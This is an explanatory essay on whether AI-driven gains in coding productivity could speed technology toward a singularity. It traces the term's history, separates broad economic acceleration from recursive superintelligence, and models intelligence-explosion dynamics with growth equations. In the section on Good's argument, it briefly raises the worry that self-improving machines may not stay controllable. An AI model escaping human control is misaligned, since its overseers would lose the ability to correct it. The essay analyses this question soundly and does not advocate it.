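# Whether AI-driven gains in software productivity could accelerate technology toward a singularity

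## The claim and the two meanings of "singularity"

A technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which technology advances so fast, or moves so far beyond human control, that the past is no longer a guide to the future. Scientists and novelists have predicted one since the 1950s. The version that circulates in 2026 starts from the fact that AI systems have become good at writing computer programs, and the companies that build AI use them to write their own software. Anthropic's account of its own work, *When AI builds itself*, reports that its AI model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase by May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025.

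The argument is that if AI helps to build AI, better AI will help more, and progress will feed on itself. Pethokoukis (2026), in *Are we just 18 months away from everything changing?*, wrote that "the road to the Singularity is paved with evermore capable code". This argument has five steps, and any one of them can fail even if the earlier ones hold.

1. AI speeds up coding. Companies can count code easily, but the count can mislead. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and Anthropic calls that figure almost certainly an overstatement of the real gain, since lines of code measure quantity and reveal little about quality.
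2. Faster coding speeds up AI research. Coding is only one part of that research. If it fills two days of a researcher's five-day week and AI cuts those two days to nothing, the other three remain, and the researcher works at most 1.7 times as fast.
3. Faster research yields better AI sooner. It may not, if good ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out, or if researchers have plenty of ideas and too few computers to test them on.
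4. Better AI strengthens the next round. This requires improvement in the particular skills that AI research draws on. The gains also have to hold up: if each round adds less than the one before, the process fades.
5. The gains spread beyond AI, to medicine, energy, manufacturing and the economy at large. Much of that world runs on slow physical and social processes, and no amount of intelligence can find out in a week what a drug does over decades of use.

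Links two to four concern only AI development, while the fifth concerns everything else. Much of the confusion over the word "singularity" comes from treating these two parts as a single prediction.

### How companies make an AI model, and where code comes in

A model such as Claude is a neural network, a very large set of numbers called parameters that together turn an input into an output. Engineers write a training program to set the parameters, rather than choosing them by hand. The program runs the network on enormous quantities of text and gradually adjusts the parameters so that the network predicts the text better. Later, the program gives the network tasks and reinforces whatever led to answers that pass a check. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) estimates that training a new leading model takes about three months.

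Most of the work comes before that final run. Researchers test ideas on smaller models, compare the results and discard most of the ideas. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used 10% of its research and development computing power in 2024 for final training runs and the rest for experiments.

Progress in AI therefore depends on people, data, algorithms and compute. Compute is the computing power a company uses to train models, run experiments or operate finished models (inference). These uses compete for the same chips, so a company that runs thousands of AI agents to do research has less compute left for training and experiments.

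Algorithms are the methods that turn compute and data into a capable model. The usual measure of progress in them is algorithmic efficiency, or how little compute a developer needs to reach a given level of capability. Cunningham and colleagues use a simple gauge, the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, at predicting text. Better algorithms cut that time by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or roughly 2.5 a year. Because such gains have the same effect as extra chips, forecasters multiply them by the growth in hardware to get the growth in "effective compute". *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google DeepMind, estimates that each year a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much compute, spending on compute grows by a factor of about 2.5, and algorithms become about 3 times as efficient. Together these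 multiply effective compute by a little over 11 a year, which the report rounds down to 10.

Nearly all of AI development depends on code, including the programs that clean the data, spread a training run across thousands of chips, launch experiments and score the results. Anthropic divides the making of a model into engineering, which covers writing code, setting up machines and overseeing training, and research, which covers deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and choosing what to try next. Coding agents, AI systems that write, run and correct code over many steps with little supervision, were first used for engineering. They now also carry out experiments, but how much they can take over deciding which experiments to run is still an open question.

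"Software" ordinarily means programs such as browsers, payroll systems and apps, but writers on AI progress often use the word differently. Davidson and colleagues use it for every way of improving AI without more compute, including training algorithms, improvements that developers add after training, and artificially generated training data. Their term "software intelligence explosion" therefore refers to gains in AI, not a surge in new apps. A company might ship ten times as many ordinary programs and learn nothing new about training models, while a new training method might take fifty lines of code and months of experiments to get right. Coding tools raise productivity in writing ordinary programs. Links two and three concern whether that leads to faster progress in AI software.

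Two measures of "better AI" are common. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines scores on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single scale, so that models from different years can be compared. The time horizon, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, is the length of task that a model completes successfully half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Anthropic reports a time horizon of about four minutes for its best model of March 2024 and twelve hours for one released two years later.

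Both measures have limits as evidence of acceleration. Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that METR's tasks go up to only 16 hours of human work. Even an infinite time horizon would mean only perfect reliability on tasks of that kind, and a model could reach it and still lack creativity or the ability to learn on the job. The shape of a progress curve also depends on the scale. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the Elo rating scale, but exponentially when measured by their odds of beating a fixed opponent. Both scales are valid, so a curve that bends upward on one graph of AI progress may be straight on another.

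### Where the word came from

The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation in the 1950s with the computing pioneer John von Neumann. Von Neumann said that the ever faster progress of technology seemed to approach "some essential singularity" beyond which human affairs could not continue as people knew them. He apparently meant ordinary technological progress, not superhuman intelligence.

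The idea of a superhuman mind came from the British mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that could far surpass any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better ones, and Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. He also thought it more likely than not that people would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century.

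The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge combined Good's idea with von Neumann's word. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, called the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence a singularity because existing models of the world would stop working at that point. He wrote that superhumanity was "the essence of the Singularity", and that without it the world would get only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". He thought greater-than-human intelligence could come through AI, computer networks, close links between people and machines, or biology. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

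The inventor Ray Kurzweil moved back toward von Neumann's sense. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) argues that technology in general speeds up because each generation of tools helps to build the next. His favourite evidence was computer speed per dollar, which doubled every three years in the first half of the twentieth century and every year by its end. He estimated that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century would bring some 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. In his account, this general trend produces machine intelligence beyond the human level, which then speeds up the trend further. He called the result "a rupture in the fabric of human history", but conceded that, mathematically, growth rates would stay finite.

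Yudkowsky (2007), an AI theorist, complained that the different meanings of "singularity" had been mixed into a "Singularity paste". He separated three schools: accelerating change (Kurzweil), an unpredictable future beyond an event horizon (Vinge) and the intelligence explosion (Good and Yudkowsky himself). He observed that the mild forms of these views support one another, but the strong forms conflict. For example, anyone who extends today's smooth curve of computer progress to 2099 is denying that smarter-than-human machines would break the curve before then.

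Economists also apply the word to growth. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2015) defined the singularity as a boundary after which improvements in computing and AI make economic growth accelerate sharply. His tests, which predate coding agents by a decade, suggested that the singularity was not near. "Explosive growth" in this literature usually means growth about ten times as fast as today's. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, distinguish two extreme cases. In a "Type I" explosion, growth rates rise without bound but stay finite at every moment. In a "Type II" explosion, output becomes infinite by a definite date.

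Only Type II is a singularity in the mathematician's sense, a point in time at which a quantity in a model becomes infinite. Ord illustrates it with a toy model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Suppose AI systems do the research to design faster chips, then run on those chips. The first doubling of speed takes two years, the next one year, the next six months, and so on, so speed becomes infinite after four years. Accelerating growth does not always produce a singularity. An AI whose capability grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next, 30% in the one after, and so on would outrun any exponential curve but would not become infinitely capable on any date. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite; the models stop fitting before then. Genewein and colleagues note that people now use the word more loosely, for the outcome of any rapid take-off in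 AI.

### Broad acceleration and recursive superintelligence

This history produced two claims that are both still called "the singularity." Broad acceleration means technological and economic progress speeding up across many fields, with people still directing the work. Recursive superintelligence means AI systems repeatedly improving AI until it far exceeds the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks.

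Broad acceleration has happened before. The Industrial Revolution raised world growth from near zero to more than 2% a year without AI (Trammell and Korinek, *Economic growth under transformative AI*). A similar acceleration from AI would require chemists, engineers, accountants and many other workers each to get more done, but it would not require AI to act on its own or even to improve. Anthropic thinks models are unlikely to stop improving, but expects major changes even if they do, as businesses adopt existing models. *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), by OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, gives the best-known optimistic picture of gradual change. He writes that "the singularity happens bit by bit", with people adapting and finding new things to do. He also expects superintelligence, so his essay makes both claims.

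Recursive superintelligence requires only one feedback loop, in which AI systems propose training methods, write the code, run the experiments, judge the results and train a successor that does all of this better. The loop could start inside a single company, without any change in hospitals, farms or ministries. Davidson and colleagues expect AI companies to automate this loop before any other. The work is entirely virtual, the companies can observe their own staff doing it and generate the data needed to automate it, and each round takes months, whereas building a chip factory takes years. National productivity could stay flat in the statistics while the loop accelerated, or rise for years without one.

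Economic theory gives a clearer reason to keep the two meanings apart. In one model by Aghion and colleagues, output becomes infinite in finite time even though machines do only part of the work in production and research, and this does not require superintelligence first. The result depends on how easily machines can replace people. If every task is essential and the remaining human tasks are hard to substitute, scarce labour limits growth. In another of their models, AI improves itself without limit at cognitive tasks, but the direct effect on output may still be modest if physical tasks remain essential to production.

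In a second route in the same model, the superintelligence also speeds up invention in the physical tasks, and output explodes after all. So either development could set off the other. The effect in the opposite direction is already visible at single firms, where better AI brings in revenue that buys the chips used to make still better AI. Cunningham and colleagues call such effects self-evident. They also allow for a case in which AI rapidly gets better at the narrow skill of improving algorithms but hardly better at most other work, so that the loop runs fast with little effect on the economy.

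### The steps in between

People on both sides of the argument often go straight from "AI helps to build AI" to "an explosion follows", but there are several distinct conditions between the two. The definitions below mostly follow Cunningham and colleagues, and the last follows Ord.

| Condition | Meaning | Why it may go no further |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback loop | What AI systems produce today helps to make the AI systems of tomorrow | The effect may be tiny; most technologies feed back into their own making |
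| Speed-up | AI progress runs faster than it would on human work alone | The pace may settle at a higher level and stay there |
| Full automation of AI research | AI systems do all the research, including the choice of problems, at least as well as people | New ideas may get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them |
| Self-sustaining acceleration | AI progress keeps speeding up even if human researchers and computing power stop growing | Growth can keep speeding up without ever becoming infinite, or can hit a ceiling |
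| Mathematical singularity | A quantity in a model becomes infinite at a definite time | Physical limits make the model fail first |

The rows are not necessarily in chronological order. Acceleration is self-sustaining if AI progress would keep speeding up with no growth in the number of human researchers or in computing power. Progress may first meet this condition while both are still growing and people are still doing part of the work. Full automation could also bring an initial jump in progress but no acceleration after it. Good did not allow for this possibility when he wrote "unquestionably." Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish research that AI could do from research that it actually does, since slow adoption or regulation might keep people in jobs that machines could fill.

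The phrase "recursive self-improvement" is used in different ways. Ord deliberately applies it to the whole range from cases where humans do almost all the work to cases where AI does all of it, even if the gains soon fade. By that definition it began years ago, and one of his examples is an AI system from 2022 that found a more efficient way to multiply matrices, an operation central to neural networks. Anthropic uses the phrase for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, which has not happened and is not inevitable. Ord and Anthropic would therefore disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun, but only because they define it differently.

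"Intelligence explosion" also has more than one meaning. Davidson and colleagues apply it to any fast AI progress driven by a feedback loop in which AI helps improve AI, without setting a threshold. Cunningham and colleagues reserve it for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. "Recursive self-improvement", in its wide sense, means that AI systems contribute to making better AI systems. People can already observe this, and a writer who means the fully autonomous case can add the word "autonomous". In 2025, Altman used a compromise, describing researchers' use of AI to find better algorithms as "a larval version of recursive self-improvement".

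## The case that faster software speeds up technology as a whole

The claim that technology will accelerate broadly is about economic growth, and it doesn't require any view on how intelligent machines will become. Pethokoukis uses the word "singularity" for economic growth so fast and transformative that ordinary economic reasoning stops being a reliable guide. Altman's reason to expect such growth is that intelligence and energy, which he says have long been the main limits on human progress, will both become abundant in the 2030s. He expects most of the gain to come through science, because if researchers can do a decade's work in a year, the rate of progress will "obviously be quite different".

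A year after that essay, Altman no longer placed the singularity in the future. "We are now, like, in the singularity," he said on a podcast in July 2026, as quoted in Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026). Elon Musk said much the same. Axios added that people still choose the research goals, check the results and run the computing infrastructure.

That mixture of fast machines and human direction matches the second of three futures Anthropic describes. In the first, AI stops improving and today's models spread through the economy. In the second, companies automate most of AI development, people still set directions and judge results, and efficiency gains compound. In the third, AI systems design their own successors, and the pace of progress depends largely on the supply of compute. Anthropic thinks the evidence points to the second, in which a company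 of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000.

Faster coding could reach the rest of technology through research, through revenue and through chips.

### Cheaper code and more research

Nearly every science depends on software. A biologist needs programs to control the microscope, clean up the images and count the cells. A materials scientist simulates an alloy before making it. Much of this code is written to answer one question in one laboratory, and few laboratories can afford a programmer, so scientists leave some questions unstudied because the code would take six months to write.

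When code takes less effort to write, existing projects finish sooner, and projects that were not worth doing become worthwhile. The second effect matters more. Saving a researcher two days a week cannot double her output, but easier coding can also help her get more out of the slow parts of her work.

Suppose a chemist can make and test 50 compounds a year, and one in a hundred works. She finds one every two years, and writing up her data faster hardly changes that. Now suppose faster programming lets her build a simulation that rules out most of the bad candidates in advance, so that one in ten of the compounds she makes works. She then finds five a year, ten times as many, without making or testing any more compounds. But the simulation has to be right about the chemistry, and faster programming does not supply the measurements needed to check it. The gain should be largest where scientists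 already know the underlying laws and lacked only the programs, and smallest where nobody yet knows what to simulate.

The evidence so far fits that pattern. Mathematics requires no laboratory work, and by August 2026 OpenAI's Astra model had solved or substantially advanced ten long-standing problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Anthropic's staff use Claude for work they would otherwise not have done. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, work that the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years. There is less evidence from the laboratory sciences. Altman says scientists have told him that AI makes them two or three times as productive, but people tend to overestimate how much AI speeds them up.

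Some programmers have gone further and use their AI tools to improve the tools. *Hyperproductivity* (Newman, 2025) describes several such teams, which one of their managers calls "compounding teams". The programmer Jesse Vincent, for example, built a library of written instructions, or skills, for Claude. To add one, he has Claude devise a task that the skill should help with, then check that an agent fails the task without the skill and succeeds with it. One of the first skills he taught it was how to create skills. A person still decides what to add, so this falls well short of an AI that builds its successor, but each week's work makes the next week's faster.

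Newman was cautious about how far this would go. The teams he knew of worked on small, new projects, chose tasks that suited their tools, and may have been exceptional. The first limit has weakened since he wrote, because Claude now does most of the coding in Anthropic's large, long-established codebase. The other two still make it hard to predict what an average laboratory or firm would gain.

### Revenue that buys better AI

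The route through revenue, which Altman calls a flywheel, would work even if people did all the AI research. A company sells access to a useful model. The income and the investment it attracts pay for more chips. With more chips, the company can serve more customers, and it can run more experiments and larger training runs to build a better model, which earns more.

A flywheel of this kind accelerates growth only if the growth rate itself rises. A business that triples every year is growing exponentially, but at a constant rate. The growth rate of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue did rise until the summer of 2026. *An update on AI's most important number* (Josh You and Lynette Bye, 2026) adds together the two companies' run rates (recent revenue extrapolated to a full year), so that customers who moved from one to the other don't count as growth. The total tripled in 2024, more than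 quadrupled in 2025, and then rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026, a pace of more than sixfold a year.

Revenue growth at Anthropic and OpenAI slowed in the autumn. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, about twelve times what it was a year earlier, but its quarter-on-quarter growth fell from 144% to 47%, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. OpenAI grew by 50% between the second and third quarters, according to Landymore (2026) in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*. But at the end of November its annualized revenue was $50 billion, roughly the same as two months before and nearly 20% below the company's internal outlook, according to people who spoke to the Wall Street Journal, whose report Hindustan Times published as *OpenAI Trails Internal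 Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*. They blamed much of this on a lacklustre response to OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2. If they are right, growth stalled at the last link in the chain, where each new model is supposed to earn more than the one before.

Two flat months at one company prove little, and Anthropic is still growing at a rate that almost no company of its size has matched. Bloomberg Opinion's *Anthropics IPO Dreams May Be Eclipsed By the Cloud* points out that growth of 50% a quarter still multiplies sales about fivefold in a year. But the best evidence of acceleration in this channel was the continuing rise in Anthropic's growth rate, which has now stopped.

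In the spring, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* had named this as something to watch. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. If Anthropic kept its pace after overtaking OpenAI, the whole field would speed up. If it had grown mainly by taking market share, its growth would fall toward OpenAI's. A rise of 47% a quarter is about 4.7-fold a year, much closer to OpenAI's old rate than to Anthropic's.

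The link from revenue to compute has held up better. Anthropic's spending on compute fell from 251% of its sales in early 2025 to 48% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Don't expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon*. Investors had been paying for most of the chips, but by mid-2026 revenue from customers could cover the cost. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that this spending has grown about fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI. It reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, and its share of revenue rose again to well over half.

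Part of the extra money went on higher prices. Anthropic blamed its third-quarter operating loss mainly on compute bought on short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than its long-term deals. Todd had noted in the spring that the price of compute had risen by 30% in four months, after years of falling by about 30% a year. He counted a lasting rise as a possible sign of take-off, since chips that can do more valuable work should cost more to rent. Higher prices also mean each dollar of revenue buys less compute.

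Falling AI prices are a further complication, because they help research but reduce AI developers' revenue. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, now account for more than a third of businesses' AI use, up from 23% a year earlier, according to a survey that Bloomberg Opinion cites. Microsoft and Meta have cut back their use of Claude to save money. A laboratory that gets a good enough model for almost nothing benefits, but its savings do not fund the training of new models.

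Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to buying far more compute. Anthropic's commitments total about $895 billion, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure, and OpenAI's total around $750 billion by the end of the decade. But their compute has grown faster than the world's, which is possible only if they take a larger share of the total. Epoch AI expects that within a few years the companies' growth may depend much more directly on how many chips the world produces.

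AI production is already straining the economy's capacity to invest. Meta, Amazon, Oracle, Google and Microsoft spent $230 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, 118% more than a year earlier, according to Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI*. Their spending over nine months equaled 2.3% of US GDP, and the only comparable concentration of investment may be the railway boom after the Civil War. Keeping up the recent rate of growth in AI would require much more investment.

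### AI that designs chips and then builds them

Some advocates expect AI to relieve the chip shortage. "Three Types of Intelligence Explosion", by Davidson and colleagues, describes three feedback loops that would start one after another. In the software loop, AI finds better algorithms, which get more computing done on existing chips. In the chip-technology loop, AI designs better chips, so each factory produces more computing power. In the chip-production loop, AI and robots build more factories.

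The feedback loops get slower as they move away from software. A company can use a new algorithm in its next training run, but a new chip must be designed, tested and manufactured before anyone can use it, and a new factory takes years to build. The slower loops raise the limit on what the faster ones can achieve, since a fixed stock of chips limits even an excellent algorithm.

Chip design is a natural next step for AI that can program. Much of the work already resembles software development, because engineers describe a chip in specialised code and test it in simulation long before a factory makes it. Pethokoukis listed optimising chips among the jobs that autonomous engineering agents were starting to do in May 2026.

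The argument extends to the physical economy because chip production needs robots. Altman imagines that people make the first million humanoid robots in the ordinary way. Those robots then mine and refine minerals, drive trucks and run factories to build more robots, chip plants and data centres. If every robot could build another each year, a million robots would become about a billion in ten years. Factories that added a fixed million a year would bring the total to only eleven million. Once this loop is running, its speed depends on how long a robot takes to build another, and code matters only if it shortens that time.

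This route is the most powerful of the three, because robots that can run a chip factory can run other factories too, but it has the least evidence behind it. Altman forecast that robots able to do real-world tasks might arrive in 2027, and the current construction boom still depends on human builders.

The routes also reinforce one another. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows elevenfold a year through better algorithms, higher spending and cheaper computing. AI research mainly improves the algorithms, while revenue funds the spending and chip design lowers the cost. Because the yearly gains multiply, raising each of the three growth factors by a fifth would increase the growth in effective compute to more than nineteenfold a year. Pethokoukis's newsletter piece *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public* likewise treats Altman's forecast as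 describing several feedback loops running at once.

### How much people can still do

None of these routes requires AI that works without people. Anthropic concludes that AI development would speed up even if Claude never learned to judge which problems are worth pursuing. Big ideas such as the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, come years apart. In between, researchers mostly make systems larger, see what breaks and fix it, and Claude is already good at that. If setting the direction is only a few per cent of the work and Claude handles the rest, each researcher can oversee far more.

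The arithmetic supports this up to a point. If people must do 5% of the work and the rest takes none of their time, one person can direct at most 20 times as much as before. If they must do 1%, the limit is 100 times. For a company of 100 to do the work of 10,000, the human share must therefore fall to 1% or less. To do the work of 100,000, it must fall to 0.1%, or about half a minute for every eight hours of work, and it is hard to say what people would still be deciding in that time. The modest form of Anthropic's second scenario does leave people in charge, but its largest numbers describe something close to the third.

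Lasting acceleration requires AI tools to keep improving, but it does not require superintelligence. If AI no better than today's doubled every worker's output over ten years as firms learned to use it, annual growth would rise by about seven percentage points for that decade, a very large increase by historical standards. Growth would then return to its old pace at a higher level of income. The case for lasting acceleration therefore depends on feedback, not on adoption alone. The tools could sustain it without surpassing the best scientists, as long as they kept taking over more of the work that surrounds a scientist's decisions.

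### The comparison with earlier programming tools

Programmers have had large productivity gains before. Compilers let them write readable instructions instead of machine code. Open-source software let them reuse other people's work for free. Cloud computing let small firms rent machines they could never have bought. Each of these made software much cheaper to produce, but economic growth in rich countries shows no obvious jump after any of them. AI coding tools may follow the same pattern.

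One reply is that the trend already includes the effects of the earlier tools. Growth might have slowed without them, so the lack of a jump does not show that they had no effect. Altman similarly describes technological progress as "one smooth curve" that looks vertical ahead and flat behind. This is reasonable, but if AI belongs on the same curve as the compiler, the natural forecast is that the trend will continue, whereas Pethokoukis's transformative growth requires growth to rise above that trend.

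A better reply is that AI is a different kind of tool from the earlier ones. A compiler can become faster by compiling its own source code, but repeating the process brings no further gain. When people use an AI model to help build the next one, the new model is more capable and can help in ways the old one could not. Revenue from AI also pays for training a better product, whereas open-source software earned its authors little, and most of the large revenue from cloud computing bought more machines of the same sort.

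There is also some direct evidence from Anthropic, founded in 2021. Its engineers had compilers, open-source libraries and the cloud from the start, and chatbots that could suggest code from 2023, yet the number of lines of code each engineer added per day stayed flat through 2024. It began to climb in 2025, when Claude started to run code as well as suggest it, and climbed faster in 2026, when Claude could work alone for longer. Activity also jumped on GitHub, the platform that hosts much of the world's software. Programmers there saved about one billion changes to their code in all of 2025, and by mid-2026 they and their agents were saving 275 million a week.

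These figures show that coding agents have changed the production of code in a way that chatbots did not. They only partly answer the objection, which was about growth. Newman, who takes the compounding teams seriously, doubts that Windows and Office would be ten times better if Microsoft's engineers worked ten times faster. The reply to the objection is strongest for software used in other technical work, such as training runs, chip design or drug simulation. For software that people use directly, the old pattern could easily repeat.

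### What the case predicts

In his essay, Altman expected 2026 to bring systems that could produce new insights, and results in mathematics have since proved him right. His forecast for robots is for 2027. He also expects one person in 2030 to get much more done than one person could in 2020, which is harder to check because he does not say how much more.

The revenue route can be tested sooner. If it is working, the combined growth of the AI companies should pick up again when better models arrive, as OpenAI's sales did after it launched GPT-6 in September 2026. If OpenAI's flat autumn turns into a flat year while its models keep improving, better AI is no longer bringing in the money for the next round. Newman lists signs that the gains are spreading among users: many more compounding teams, ready-made tools in place of home-made ones, use on large and old projects, and use outside programming.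 If the method works only on small new projects, he expects a great many small new programs and little else.

Anthropic's revenue per employee rose from $1.4 million to more than $6.6 million in the year to September 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. Its revenue over the previous twelve months grew by about 1,200%, while its staff grew by about 170%. The case predicts this sort of change, but booming demand for Anthropic's product would raise the figure even if its engineers worked no faster. Anthropic's customers are a fairer test. If today's models increasingly let a firm of 100 do the work of 1,000, as Anthropic believes, output per employee should jump at the hospital suppliers, engineering firms and drug companies that buy AI, even where demand for what they sell has hardly changed.

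## The case that automated AI research leads to superintelligence

The argument that AI research could speed itself up until it produces superintelligence is sixty years old, but for most of that time it was made only in words. A small group of economists and forecasters has since expressed it in equations, and in November 2026 several prominent forecasters concluded that the intelligence explosion could begin in 2027.

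### Good's argument

Good reasoned that an ultraintelligent machine, being better than people at every intellectual activity, would also be better at designing machines. Since people were able to build it, it should be able to build a better machine, which would be a better designer still. The philosopher Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, restates the idea as a sequence in which each generation of machines builds a more intelligent one.

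Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", because machines would do the inventing from then on. He added the condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Many who now defend his argument doubt that this condition will hold and publish their forecasts as warnings.

Good's argument implies that each machine will improve on the last, but not by how much. Suppose the first machine designs a successor 10% better than itself, that successor designs one 5% better, the next manages 2.5%, and so on. Every generation is better than the one before, but none is more than about 21% better than the first machine. An explosion requires gains that hold up or grow. Whether they do depends on how fast improvement gets harder compared with how fast the machines doing the work get better, and Good's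 passage doesn't establish either rate.

### A large workforce of ordinary researchers

Good also started with a machine better than everyone at everything, but the modern version of the argument starts with less capable AI. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, begins with AI that can do every task in AI research about as well as the people who do it now. Eth and Davidson also assume that the supply of chips stays fixed. Sceptics had objected that AI could not design and build better chips fast enough to sustain an intelligence explosion, so Eth and Davidson asked whether better software alone could sustain one.

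This version of the argument depends on the number of AI researchers rather than their brilliance. Training a leading model takes far more compute than running one copy of it. Eth and Davidson estimate that once training ends, the same chips could run hundreds of thousands of copies of a 2025 model, each producing about ten words a second. The number of copies should reach many millions within a few years. Perhaps a few hundred thousand people worldwide do AI software research of any kind, and most of them work far from the frontier.

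The effective workforce might be much smaller at first. The earliest systems to match human experts may need thousands of seconds of thinking to equal one second of a person's thought, in which case ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people. Later gains in efficiency would reduce this disadvantage. Eth and Davidson roughly guess that the efficiency of AI software, which was doubling about every six months when they wrote, would double every month or two soon after full automation.

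In one thought experiment, AI systems write research papers that make AI more efficient. Each AI writes one paper a month, and the first two papers double efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AIs. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two AIs need three months to write them. If the doubling after that takes eighteen papers, four AIs need four and a half months. The workforce keeps doubling, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

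Now suppose that each doubling needs only one and a half times as many papers as the last. The second doubling takes three papers and six weeks, and the third takes just under five weeks. Even an endless series of doublings would fit into eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress speeds up only if the work needed for each doubling grows by less than a factor of two, because the workforce doubles each time.

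### The growth equation

Economists had an equation for this long before anyone had the AI. Ord traces it to the economist Charles Jones, who published it in 1995 to explain growth in technology generally. Let A be algorithmic efficiency and L the amount of research labour. Then:

rate of improvement in A = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

The constant δ stands for the productivity of one researcher. The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for researchers repeating one another's work and spending time coordinating. If λ were 1, doubling the number of researchers would double the rate of progress. In practice λ is smaller, and at λ = 0.6, doubling the number of researchers multiplies the rate of progress by 2^0.6, or about 1.5.

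The exponent β (beta) allows for ideas getting harder to find. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which turns the rate of improvement into a growth rate:

growth rate of A = δ × L^λ × A^(−β)

If β is 0.5 and the number of researchers stays the same, the growth rate of A falls by half by the time A has quadrupled. With λ at 0.6, a company would need about 3.2 times as many researchers to restore the original rate.

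Eth and Davidson note that the number of researchers grew exponentially during the twentieth century while economic growth stayed roughly constant. Jones's explanation was that better technology allowed the population to grow, and a larger population contained more researchers. That feedback is slow because it takes a couple of decades to raise and train a scientist.

AI would make the same feedback fast. If AI does all the research, the amount of labour depends on how many copies a company can run, which is compute (C) multiplied by efficiency (A). When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips hold twice as many researchers. Replacing L with C × A gives:

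rate of improvement in A = δ × C^λ × A^λ × A^(1−β) = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

Dividing by A again gives the growth rate:

growth rate of A = δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β)

With compute fixed, only A changes on the right-hand side. If λ is smaller than β, each gain in efficiency makes the next one slower. If the two are equal, growth is exponential. If λ is larger, each gain makes the next one faster, and growth is faster than exponential. Each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before.

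The table below shows the case where β is 0.5 and the first doubling takes one month. Ten doublings make AI about a thousand times as efficient.

| λ | Each doubling compared with the last | First ten doublings | Next ten | Ten after that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | about 7% shorter | 7.5 months | 3.7 months | 1.9 months |
| 0.5 | the same | 10 months | 10 months | 10 months |
| 0.4 | about 7% longer | 13.9 months | 27.9 months | 55.7 months |

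At λ = 0.6, infinitely many doublings take about 15 months in total, while at λ = 0.4 the first thirty alone take eight years. This small change in λ turns an explosion into a slowdown, and nobody has measured λ or β to anything like that precision. Published estimates of λ/β fall on both sides of one.

Progress is fast at first even if each doubling of efficiency takes longer than the last. With λ at 0.4, efficiency rises a thousandfold in 14 months, because the first doubling takes only a month. Eth and Davidson consider a steeper slowdown, with each doubling taking 35% longer than the one before, and still get about a thirtyfold improvement in just under a year. They think that is perhaps similar to a year of recent progress from all sources, and the improvement would come when AI could already do its developers' work.

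The equation itself is open to doubt. Eth and Davidson defend it by pointing to products such as transistors and solar panels, whose costs have fallen for decades by a steady percentage with each doubling of cumulative production. They concede, however, that most of this evidence is indirect and that another relationship might describe AI better. They call an explosion "at least decently likely" if AI research is fully automated and people do not slow it, but add that nobody can be confident either way.

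### How fast and how far

Taken literally, the first row of the table implies infinite efficiency after 15 months. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Tom Houlden, sets an upper limit on the process. They ran many simulations, each starting when a company fully automates its research, with randomly drawn values for the uncertain quantities.

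They assumed that a company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, which increases the amount of labour 900-fold. Progress speeds up much less, because research also needs compute for experiments and the simulations hold compute fixed. In one of their calculations, having 30 times as many researchers speeds up progress 2.8 times, and having them think 30 times as fast adds a factor of 5.5, for a combined speed-up of about 15 times. They also used other evidence, including a survey of five AI researchers, who estimated that overall progress would speed up between twofold and twentyfold. They settled on a speed-up in software progress of 2 to 32 times, with a median of 8.

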